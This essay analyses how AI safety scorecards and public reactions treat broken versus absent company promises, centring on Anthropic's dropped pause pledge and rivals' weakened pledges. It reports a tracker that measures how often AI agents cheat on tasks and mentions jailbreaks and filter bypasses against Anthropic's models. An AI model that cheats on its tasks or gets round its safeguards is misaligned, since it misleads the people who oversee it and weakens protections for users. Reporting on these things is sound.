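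These comments fit the pattern Stein-Perlman warned about, because the companies criticized for retreating are the ones that had promised something. The grades don't fit it, since Anthropic still has the best framework grade of the nine companies and its overall score barely changed after it dropped the pause pledge. It scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published two months before the change, and 2.66 in the first edition afterwards.

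The withdrawal may have lowered Anthropic's score even though the total barely changed. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions, and Anthropic may have gained points elsewhere that offset a deduction. Nobody outside the institute can check, because it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Anthropic still scored far above every company that had never published a framework.

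Comparing the four companies without frameworks gives a more direct test of whether reviewers penalize a broken promise. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, according to Stelling and colleagues, who list Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu. By signing, both promised to publish a framework by February 2025, and neither did. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. If reviewers had penalized the broken promise in addition to the missing framework, Mistral and Z.ai should have worse Safety Frameworks grades than Alibaba and DeepSeek.

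Z.ai, which signed safety commitments, has the same D- as Alibaba, which did not. Mistral, which also signed, has the same F as DeepSeek, which did not. Four letter grades can hide small differences, and the companies differ in other respects. Still, the reviewers seem to have graded mainly what each company had in place. Mistral's signature even counted slightly in its favor, although it hadn't done the main thing it promised.

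Reviewers marked companies down for bad conduct where they had evidence of it. In the Governance and Accountability domain, they found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records on protecting employees who report safety problems that fell short of their whistleblowing policies. They wrote that Meta's grade was "brought down" by its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other efforts to suppress dissent.

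Some reviewers noticed that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation. A score that only counted breaches would have ranked them above Meta. But the index gave Meta a D+ and gave the other three, which had no known policy, an F each. In this case, having a policy and falling short of it was better for a company's grade than having none.

Readers who see only the coverage may rank the companies differently than the index does. Axios put the retreat from safety pledges in its headline and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies in the index, as having weakened theirs. So although the grades don't reward companies for staying silent, published criticism can still fall more heavily on those that promised more.

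### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last and told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run and modify the models themselves. It argued that each customer can then build in the safety controls its situation requires. It also said that letting a handful of companies privately decide what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models subject to independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

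The objection to the choice of items on the checklist has some force. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that has published its weights can do very little about that. Any fixed checklist reflects its makers' ideas about how a responsible developer behaves, so a company with a different approach will lose points even if it follows that approach honestly. As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several members of its panel share its concerns.

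Most of what Mistral scored badly on has little to do with open weights. It could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases its models. Meta's framework, for example, covers open releases and requires its safeguards to withstand attackers who retrain an openly released model. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for Current Harms, while Mistral got an F after performing poorly on the benchmarks.

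Mistral therefore ranks last partly because of how the institute defines responsible development, not because it made commitments. If anything, its score is lower because it lacks them.

### Scorecards that leave out companies without promises

The SaferAI ratings reward companies for making promises, whether or not they keep them. Stelling and colleagues score each framework on 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for limited information, 50% for decent information with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for the highest possible standard. A framework scores lower for saying that the company "may consider" doing something than for saying that it "will".

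Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. G42 came third with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the pause pledge. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

Under this method a firm promise can only help a company, the reverse of a breach count.

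The scores of Meta and Google DeepMind show how much the wording of commitments matters. SaferAI rated Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's slight lead to its more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which scored companies mainly on what they did, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. An earlier edition of the SaferAI ratings placed Meta above Google DeepMind, which responded that the report missed some of its safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

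SaferAI also used to count research papers and safety reports on individual models. It stopped because large companies publish more of them, and because a paper may describe a single experiment that the company never repeated. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer to small companies, but it also means that companies lose no points for breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a safety report despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. They accept that their method may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments to improve their reputation.

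SaferAI scores commitments as they are currently written, so a company that deletes one loses the points it earned for it. The ratings are therefore a poor explanation for why any company they cover would cut its promises.

The ranking's weak spot is that it leaves out companies that haven't published a framework. Cohere published one and has the lowest score, while Mistral promised one, didn't publish it, and has no score. On SaferAI's scale, a company with no framework would get 0% on everything, but Stelling and colleagues mention six such companies, including Mistral, only in a footnote. Readers who see only the ranking would find Cohere at the bottom and might not notice that Mistral is missing.

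The study of the White House pledges has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 signatories had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. If Apple had not signed in July 2024, it would have no score, like xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which did not sign.

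Signatories had nothing to gain from disclosing little, because missing evidence scored zero and publishing more could never lower a score. The scoring was stricter than the pledges, since only one of the eight required public reporting.

The study is also lenient towards companies whose conduct contradicts their statements. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A breach that a newspaper uncovered would therefore not affect the score, as long as the company had published something suggesting it kept its word. The researchers also gave credit for a positive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual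 exploitation.

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices better matched the pledges. This is weak evidence that companies that promise more readily also do more, because the first group included most of the leading AI developers, which had more resources and more reason to publish about safety, and all 16 companies eventually made the same promises. The study included no companies that refused to sign, so it can't show whether signatories behave better than the rest.

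The Midas Project's Seoul tracker came closest to penalizing companies for making promises, because it judged signatories on whether they had kept theirs. Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed, could fail for not publishing a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed nor published one, could not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave the signatory and the non-signatory in each pair the same grades, so the different treatment would come from the tracker's selection of companies rather than any difference in their frameworks.

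How much this matters depends on whether readers know that a missing name means a missing promise.

These scorecards give a company little reason to reduce its promises once it is listed, but more reason to stay off the list. The *AI Safety Index* largely avoids this problem because it selects companies by how capable their models are, so a frontier developer can't escape a grade by promising little.

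### Testing models without regard to promises

A rater can also ignore companies' statements and test their products instead. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 to publish the results of its own safety tests on AI models. Some of these tests measure how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat on those tasks.

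Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer can't improve these figures by withdrawing a promise or declining to make one.

The three developers with those low rates are also the top three in the Future of Life Institute's index, though with Anthropic and OpenAI in reverse order. That is some reassurance that companies don't score well on the index just for paperwork. The tracker's wider results also bear on Mistral's complaint. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst, and the tests gave no credit for publishing a policy.

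But Google's two results show why a test of models can't replace an assessment of companies. Under the same safety framework, Google produced one model that cheated about eight times as often as the other. An average would describe neither model, and using only the better result would overstate Google's performance. The cheating rate also doesn't measure most of what a framework is supposed to govern, such as whether the company looked for dangerous capabilities before release, how well it protects the model from theft, whether anyone inside has the authority to stop a launch, and whether there is a plan for what to do if a later model turns out to be dangerous.

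## How people judge broken promises and silence

Most scorecards mark a company down for silence, but a grade matters to a company only if it changes what customers, investors, job applicants or lawmakers do. Many of these people will see only a headline or a ranking. If they think worse of a company that broke a promise than of one that never made it, companies have a reason to promise less, even if the raters were careful.

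Economists have studied what people infer from silence, and psychologists have studied how people judge someone who acts against the principles they promote. Their experiments involve number games, individuals and ordinary businesses, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge AI companies.

### Why silence should look bad

The standard argument in economics is that staying silent shouldn't be an advantage. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom modelled a seller who has data about a product's quality and can report or conceal any of it, but can't misreport it. The buyer purchases more when expecting higher quality. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument shortly before.

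Suppose five AI developers have each had an outside laboratory test their safeguards, and their results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. Publishing a result is free and nobody can forge one. Readers know the five results but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average result, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with 3 now gains by publishing. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its result. Economists call this unravelling.

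In Milgrom's proof, which doesn't rely on rounds like these, a seller can always reveal everything, so it never chooses a report that makes the buyer's estimate lower than the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high, and all must be exactly right. The buyer gets them right through what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that a seller withholds only very unfavorable information.

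People also interpret vague statements unfavorably. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it barely meets it. By the same reasoning, someone who reads that a developer "may consider" pausing should assume that it won't pause.

If everyone read safety frameworks this way, a company could not improve its reputation by deleting a promise or making it vaguer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers came close to this approach when they gave an F to companies with no known whistleblowing policy.

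### When silence stops looking bad

Robert Verrecchia showed in a 1983 model that unravelling can stop early if disclosure has a fixed cost. As Richarson (2001) summarizes the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the cost, the better a firm's news has to be before the firm will disclose it. Readers then can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or fairly good news that wasn't worth the cost of publishing.

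In the example, suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 0.75 points. The developers with 5, 4 and 3 still publish, in that order or together. The developer with 2 does not, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 1.25, less than the 1.5 that readers assume if it says nothing.

A company that makes a safety commitment risks being caught breaking it. If critics become harsher about breaches, more companies with decent practices may decide to stay silent. A list of broken promises can therefore give even readers who reason perfectly less reason to think badly of a silent company.

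Doubt about whether a firm has anything to disclose also protects it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold things like earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors are unsure whether the manager has the information. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each quality level from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has been tested, so the other five have nothing to publish. Those with results of 5, 4 and 3 publish. Those with 2 and 1 stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them from the untested companies, whose average quality is 3.

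| Situation | Tested developers that stay silent | What readers assume about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and everyone has a result | 1 | 1 |
| Publishing costs 0.75 points | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Publishing costs 1.25 points | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Publishing is free but half have no result | 1 and 2 | 2.6 |

*Each row starts from a point where nobody has published.*

AI companies sometimes have innocent reasons for silence. A developer that has never built an image or audio model has nothing to watermark, and a Chinese company may not promise a precaution that the law already requires. A missing safety framework is harder to explain innocently, because any leading developer could write one.

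In Dye's later model, presented in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An expert rater who knows which tests a developer must have run is in a similar position to these investors.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Limited attention therefore does little to help a seller hide unfavorable facts, as long as the buyer remembers that there is more to know. But the seller benefits a great deal if the buyer doesn't notice that anything is missing, as could easily happen with a ranking of safety frameworks that mentions Mistral only in a footnote.

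### Why promises are different from test results

The unravelling argument is about existing facts that readers can verify. It applies well to test results and to whether a company has a framework. But nobody can verify a promise about the future when a company makes it, so a careless developer can copy a careful one's pledge.

The prospect of punishment can partly make up for this. In the earlier hypothetical, each checkable promise carries a 7.5% chance of a recorded breach for Firm A, the more reliable firm, and a 20% chance for Firm B. Suppose a firm gains one unit of goodwill for making a promise and loses some larger amount for each recorded breach.

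If a breach costs 4 units, the expected loss per promise is 0.3 for Firm A and 0.8 for Firm B. Both gain by promising, so a promise doesn't help readers tell them apart. If a breach costs 10 units, the expected losses are 0.75 and 2, and only Firm A promises, so readers learn something from whether a firm promises. If a breach costs 20 units, the expected losses are 1.5 and 4, and neither firm promises.

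So promises are informative only if breaking them is penalized, but a large enough penalty stops even reliable companies from making them. Companies give up demanding promises first. In the earlier example, Firm A kept only six in ten of its hard promises, so each one carried a 30% chance of a recorded breach. With a penalty of 10 units per breach, it would lose an average of 3 units on each hard promise and be better off making only easy ones.

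### A laboratory test of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument with a game much like the example of the five developers. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver. The sender could not lie about the number. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, senders should hide nothing except perhaps a 1, and receivers who see no number should guess 1.

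Senders revealed favorable numbers and hid unfavorable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed, and found that the senders who hid more expected receivers to guess more generously. Senders' expectations were accurate on average, so they had not misunderstood the game. When receivers weren't repeatedly told how their guesses had turned out, many of their guesses and stated beliefs showed too little skepticism about hidden numbers.

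Readers of AI scorecards rarely learn whether they judged a silent developer too generously. If a developer publishes nothing about its safety testing, most people will never find out what testing it did. Experts have the same difficulty unless a leak, a lawsuit or an audit reveals what happened.

The game also made silence unusually easy to notice, because receivers knew that a number existed and that someone had chosen not to show it. Someone reading a news story about one company's broken promise gets no such reminder about the companies that promised nothing. A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For a scorecard, that could mean listing companies without a framework in the same table as the others, with a zero beside their names.

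### How harshly people judge hypocrisy

*Hypocrisy* (Alicke, Gordon and Rose, 2013) observes that someone who professes high standards runs a greater risk of hypocrisy than someone with lax ones. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) used five online studies to measure how harshly people judge hypocrites. It proposed that people dislike them because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely signals that they behave well.

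The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a first study in which 619 participants read about people such as a runner on a team where someone was doping and a student in a class where someone had cheated on an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In a second study, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

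The third study, with 451 participants, is the most relevant to broken promises because it compared people who did the same wrong thing after saying different things about it. In one scenario, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally, and Becky then does the same. Some participants read that Becky had called illegal downloading morally wrong, others that she had denied doing it, and others that she had said nothing.

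| What the wrongdoer had said | Average rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.8 |
| "I don't do that" | 36.2 |
| "That is morally wrong" | 32.1 |

Participants gave wrongdoers who stayed silent the best ratings, even though the conduct was identical. The gap between silence and a false denial was 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by convention, and the gap between silence and hypocrisy was about 0.8. A replication with 338 participants found similar gaps between silent wrongdoers and the rest. It found no clear difference between liars and hypocrites, but it was too small to detect one reliably.

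A safety commitment resembles Becky's denial more than her condemnation, since it is about the company's own conduct. But the comparison probably overstates the penalty for some breaches, because her denial was false when she made it, whereas a company may make a promise sincerely and later fail to keep it.

Everyone in the study also knew what the silent wrongdoer had done. Outsiders often know much less about a company that promises nothing, so besides avoiding the charge of hypocrisy, it may avoid blame for the conduct itself.

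### Whether admitting a failure helps

In their fourth study, Jordan and colleagues described "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, however, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious fault did not make participants judge hypocrites less harshly.

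If this carries over to companies, a developer could avoid much of the penalty by publishing its shortcomings along with its promises. It might say, for example, that it aims to publish a safety report with every release and has so far missed two. But critics can learn of a possible breach from such an admission, as they did from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. The experiment didn't test this risk, because its participants already knew about the misconduct.

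Psychologists also disagree about why an admission works. In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas discuss a rival theory that people see hypocrisy when someone enjoys a moral benefit they don't deserve. Under the false-signal theory, a company that openly drops a commitment before breaching it has corrected the signal and should escape most of the blame. Under the rival theory, readers may still resent the praise, recruits or goodwill the company gained while the promise was in force. Some criticism of Anthropic for dropping its pause pledge fits the rival theory better.

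Surprise also affects how people judge a reversal. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology advises people who change their position to explain the arguments that persuaded them, or to present themselves from the start as open to persuasion, because an expected reversal looks less hypocritical. Breaking a moral stance surprises people more than breaking a practical one, so they may judge a company more harshly for dropping a commitment it presented as a matter of principle than for dropping one it called provisional.

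### When the promise comes first

Unlike Becky, companies often state their principles after a scandal, not before. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, tested whether the order matters by giving consumers a firm's statement about its social responsibility and a conflicting report of its behaviour. The inconsistency made the firm seem more hypocritical to consumers in either order, but the effect was larger when the statement came first.

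That result gives companies a reason to delay making commitments. A developer that promises to protect whistleblowers only after a retaliation scandal may look less hypocritical than one that promised beforehand and broke the promise, even though the first developer's employees had no promised protection when they needed it.

A company that misses a goal can also look hypocritical when nobody has lied. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, distinguishes between perceptions of hypocrisy caused by deceptive practices and those caused by mere inconsistency. In six experiments on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* found that both poor results and signs of ulterior motives led people to see a firm as hypocritical. That perception led to harsh social media posts and moral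 condemnation. An AI company that tries to finish its safety tests on time and fails can therefore expect some of the same reaction as one that never intended to try.

Leading AI companies may get less benefit of the doubt than most companies. Dong et al. (2021) found that people judged a mismatch between a person's words and deeds more harshly when they saw that person as highly competent, because they were more likely to think it was deliberate or self-interested. This held even when the person's competence was in an unrelated area.

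### Firm promises and hedged ones

A company can hedge instead of making a firm promise or staying silent. *Being Dishonest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) compared speakers who said that lying is never okay, and then lied, with speakers who said that lying is sometimes okay and behaved accordingly. Across five studies with 3,080 participants, participants rewarded the absolute stance more, even though the speaker had broken it. They believed that such statements reveal something true about a person's character. The later version, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, expanded the research to six studies and 3,545 participants and again found that people penalized the flexible but honest stance more.

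This is the best evidence here against the idea that breaches push companies towards weaker wording. A developer that writes "we will pause" and doesn't may be judged less harshly than one that writes "we may decide not to pause" and doesn't. But the flexible speakers, who said "lying is sometimes okay", were openly defending something many people disapprove of, which corporate hedges rarely do. A phrase like "we will take appropriate measures" sounds responsible while committing the company to very little, and the comparison doesn't show how people would react to it. The comparison also didn't include anyone who took no position.

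An experiment with prospective investors points in the opposite direction. All participants saw the same information about a company's social performance, but the company had earlier set either a high numerical goal, a low one or a goal without numbers. Those who saw the high goal were more likely to suspect greenwashing, a misleading display of environmental or social virtue, and less willing to invest. The effect was stronger when reporting was mandatory than when it was voluntary. This experiment is closer to an AI company's situation than a conversation about lying is, because participants judged a firm's measured performance against its own stated target.

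The difference may depend on what people are judging. Someone judging a person's character may see a high standard as a good sign even when the person falls short of it, while an investor who has a target and a result can calculate the gap between them. A scorecard that reports breaches without crediting ambition encourages readers to judge companies as the investor does.

### What this means for companies and expert raters

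For a company worried about public opinion, these findings favor promises it is confident of keeping. People give a company credit for good words while they don't know how it behaves, but if they discover that it failed to live up to them, they judge it more harshly than a silent company that did the same thing. This most strongly discourages demanding, checkable promises. A company can keep much of the credit and avoid most of the risk by promising things that are easy to do or hard to check.

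It is uncertain how harshly people judge broken promises outside a laboratory. Participants in these studies rated a character or a firm just after reading about a clear failure, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. Actual breaches are often ambiguous and compete with other news, and markets and the media barely reacted when companies missed their emissions targets for 2020. But AI companies attract more attention than most, and a small group of researchers, journalists and prospective employees follows their safety policies closely.

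Expert raters should be less vulnerable to the errors in these experiments. They work from a fixed list of questions, which helps them notice what is missing, and many of them know what a frontier developer could have disclosed. They can also assess how well a company controls a particular risk, whereas participants in the hypocrisy studies judged whether someone was likeable, honest or good. If two developers skipped the same test, the one that had promised to run it may be less trustworthy, but the broken promise doesn't make its model more dangerous.

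The Future of Life Institute gave matching framework grades to signatories and non-signatories of the Seoul commitments, which is consistent with this. The match between Mistral and DeepSeek is weak evidence, though, because both got an F, the lowest grade. The reviewers criticized retreats from commitments, which suggests that experts still react to broken promises, but their expertise may keep that reaction from deciding the grade.

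## Whether AI companies respond by promising less

If people judge a company more harshly for a broken promise than for silence, a cautious company should start to promise less. The best-documented test case is Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), including how people react when a company loosens a safety policy.

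### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause when its safeguards weren't ready always had an exception. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

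Anthropic had loosened other parts of the policy too. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version allowed six months of model improvements to build up between full rounds of testing, up from three. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. But the pause pledge stayed in place until 2026.

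### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by saying that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

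| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards aren't ready, with an exception for rivals' behaviour | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Protecting models from state-backed thieves | A standard for Anthropic itself at higher risk levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
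| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher risk levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

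Anthropic kept part of its pause pledge. If it has a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its rivals with a model that capable have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Outsiders would struggle to catch Anthropic breaking either promise, since both depend on its own judgment of what competitors are doing.

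Other promises became easier to check. For example, outsiders can see whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report in the past six months. Each report must cover all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Anthropic also still promises to let staff report violations anonymously and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures.

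The Roadmap is harder to classify. It contains specific goals for security, alignment and other safety work, and Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress and report any goals it misses. A rater could score Anthropic on those goals, but missing one wouldn't break a commitment, because Anthropic has said in advance that it isn't committing to them.

### Karnofsky's case for promising less

Karnofsky always thought of the 2023 policy as a first version that Anthropic would revise. He was frustrated that many people treated it as a "sacred cow" and saw any less binding revision as dishonorable. He thinks this attitude makes people afraid to make or admit mistakes and reluctant to change what isn't working. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design if he had expected this reaction.

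Karnofsky's comment is the most direct statement by an insider that harsh reactions to broken promises can lead a company to promise less. But it is a hypothetical about a choice made more than two years earlier, and he was defending his employer's decision. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 but didn't yet work at Anthropic, so it is unclear how much his view would have changed the text. He was also complaining about opinion among people who follow AI safety, and didn't mention scorecards.

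He also objects that the pause pledge put pressure on staff to find that models weren't dangerous enough to trigger it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough that the old policy, as most people understood it, would require the company to protect them from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, so a finding that a model had crossed the threshold could have done the company enormous damage. Under version 3.0, staff can report that a model is dangerous without triggering a pause.

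Public reaction was probably part of that pressure. Nothing outside Anthropic would have forced it to pause, because it could have invoked its exception or rewritten the policy. Ignoring the pledge would have hurt the company largely because people would have been angry. But their anger could distort a risk assessment only because Anthropic had made a promise it didn't want to keep.

Karnofsky nevertheless relies on embarrassment to explain why these policies work. He says the original idea was that a company would work hard to avoid falling short of a standard it had publicly associated with safety. He thinks this happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. Making Anthropic's models resist them took work from many teams with other priorities, who had to run filters, deal with customers' complaints and decide who could have an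 exemption. He believes the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant without something very like the policy. Staff who want to change a safeguard also often point out that they will have to explain the change in the next update of a public report.

People disagree about how well the filters work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that about ten hours of effort could defeat any model's protections. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's filters didn't yet cover. Someone who had worked on that example said that a later bypass for biological weapons took about 40 hours of effort and no longer worked.

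Karnofsky expects embarrassment to make the Roadmap work too. If staff miss a goal, the company will look bad, its leaders will be annoyed and the staff will get worse performance reviews. So he wants people to be hard on a company that fails to carry out its plans, but to judge a change of plan on its merits.

Outsiders can't easily tell these apart, because a company that is about to miss a goal can revise it and offer a respectable reason. Anthropic says it will try not to lower Roadmap goals just because it can't meet them, but usually only its staff will know whether that was the reason. General suspicion of loosened promises is a crude answer to this problem. Karnofsky would still like revisions to meet some resistance, though somewhat less than this one did.

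Suppose a company gains one unit of goodwill from a promise, and there is a one in five chance that the promise will later become so burdensome that the company withdraws it. If the company would lose 3 units of goodwill by withdrawing, the expected loss is 0.6 and it makes the promise. If it would lose 10, the expected loss is 2 and it doesn't make the promise. But the smaller penalty makes the promise worth less to everyone else, because the company will withdraw it once keeping it would be worse than losing 3 units.

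### What the critics replied

Habryka's main complaint was that people had relied on the promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to its thresholds. He also cited a public exchange in which a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he was only describing what the policy contained, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

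Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agrees. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, he said that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they should have. He also said the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. If so, Anthropic benefited from a promise it later withdrew, which is a reason to criticize the company even if withdrawing was right.

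Habryka does think it was right. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. He also said people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. He had long argued that no AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers without drastic measures. In his experience, Anthropic's promise of such protection misled people about strategy. Some told him it was vital to build powerful AI before China did, and when he objected that China would simply steal it, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that.

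Whether fewer promises are a bad result depends on which promises companies stop making. If he is right about security, more fear of criticism in 2023 would have been useful, because it might have stopped Anthropic from making a promise it couldn't keep. But Stein-Perlman was worried about losing real commitments that outsiders could test.

Zvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than quietly breaking the pledge later. But he rejected Karnofsky's complaint about the reaction, arguing that people's anger at broken promises was what had enforced such promises. That anger also makes it riskier for companies to make new ones.

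Zvi and Habryka also objected when Anthropic's staff kept calling the company's new plans commitments, and Zvi suggested "intending" instead. Their objection is understandable if they feel misled, but they are in effect asking a company to make fewer promises. One reader commented under Zvi's post that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". The comment may be unfair to OpenAI, but it describes the same misdirected penalty that Stein-Perlman warned about.

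Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more positively. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the open withdrawal because they thought using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

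### The retreat from pause pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. The institute gave its reviewers the old and new wording.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
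| OpenAI | 2023: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until safeguards are specified, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | February 2025: the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold"; September 2025: no such commitment |
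| Meta | July 2025: "Stop" at the critical risk level and "Do not release" at the high level | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

The changes differ in size. Google DeepMind removed its commitment in two steps. OpenAI still says it will halt development at its highest risk level. It also attached conditions to its competitor clause: it must announce any adjustment, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The earlier OpenAI passage is about releasing models, while the later one is about developing them.

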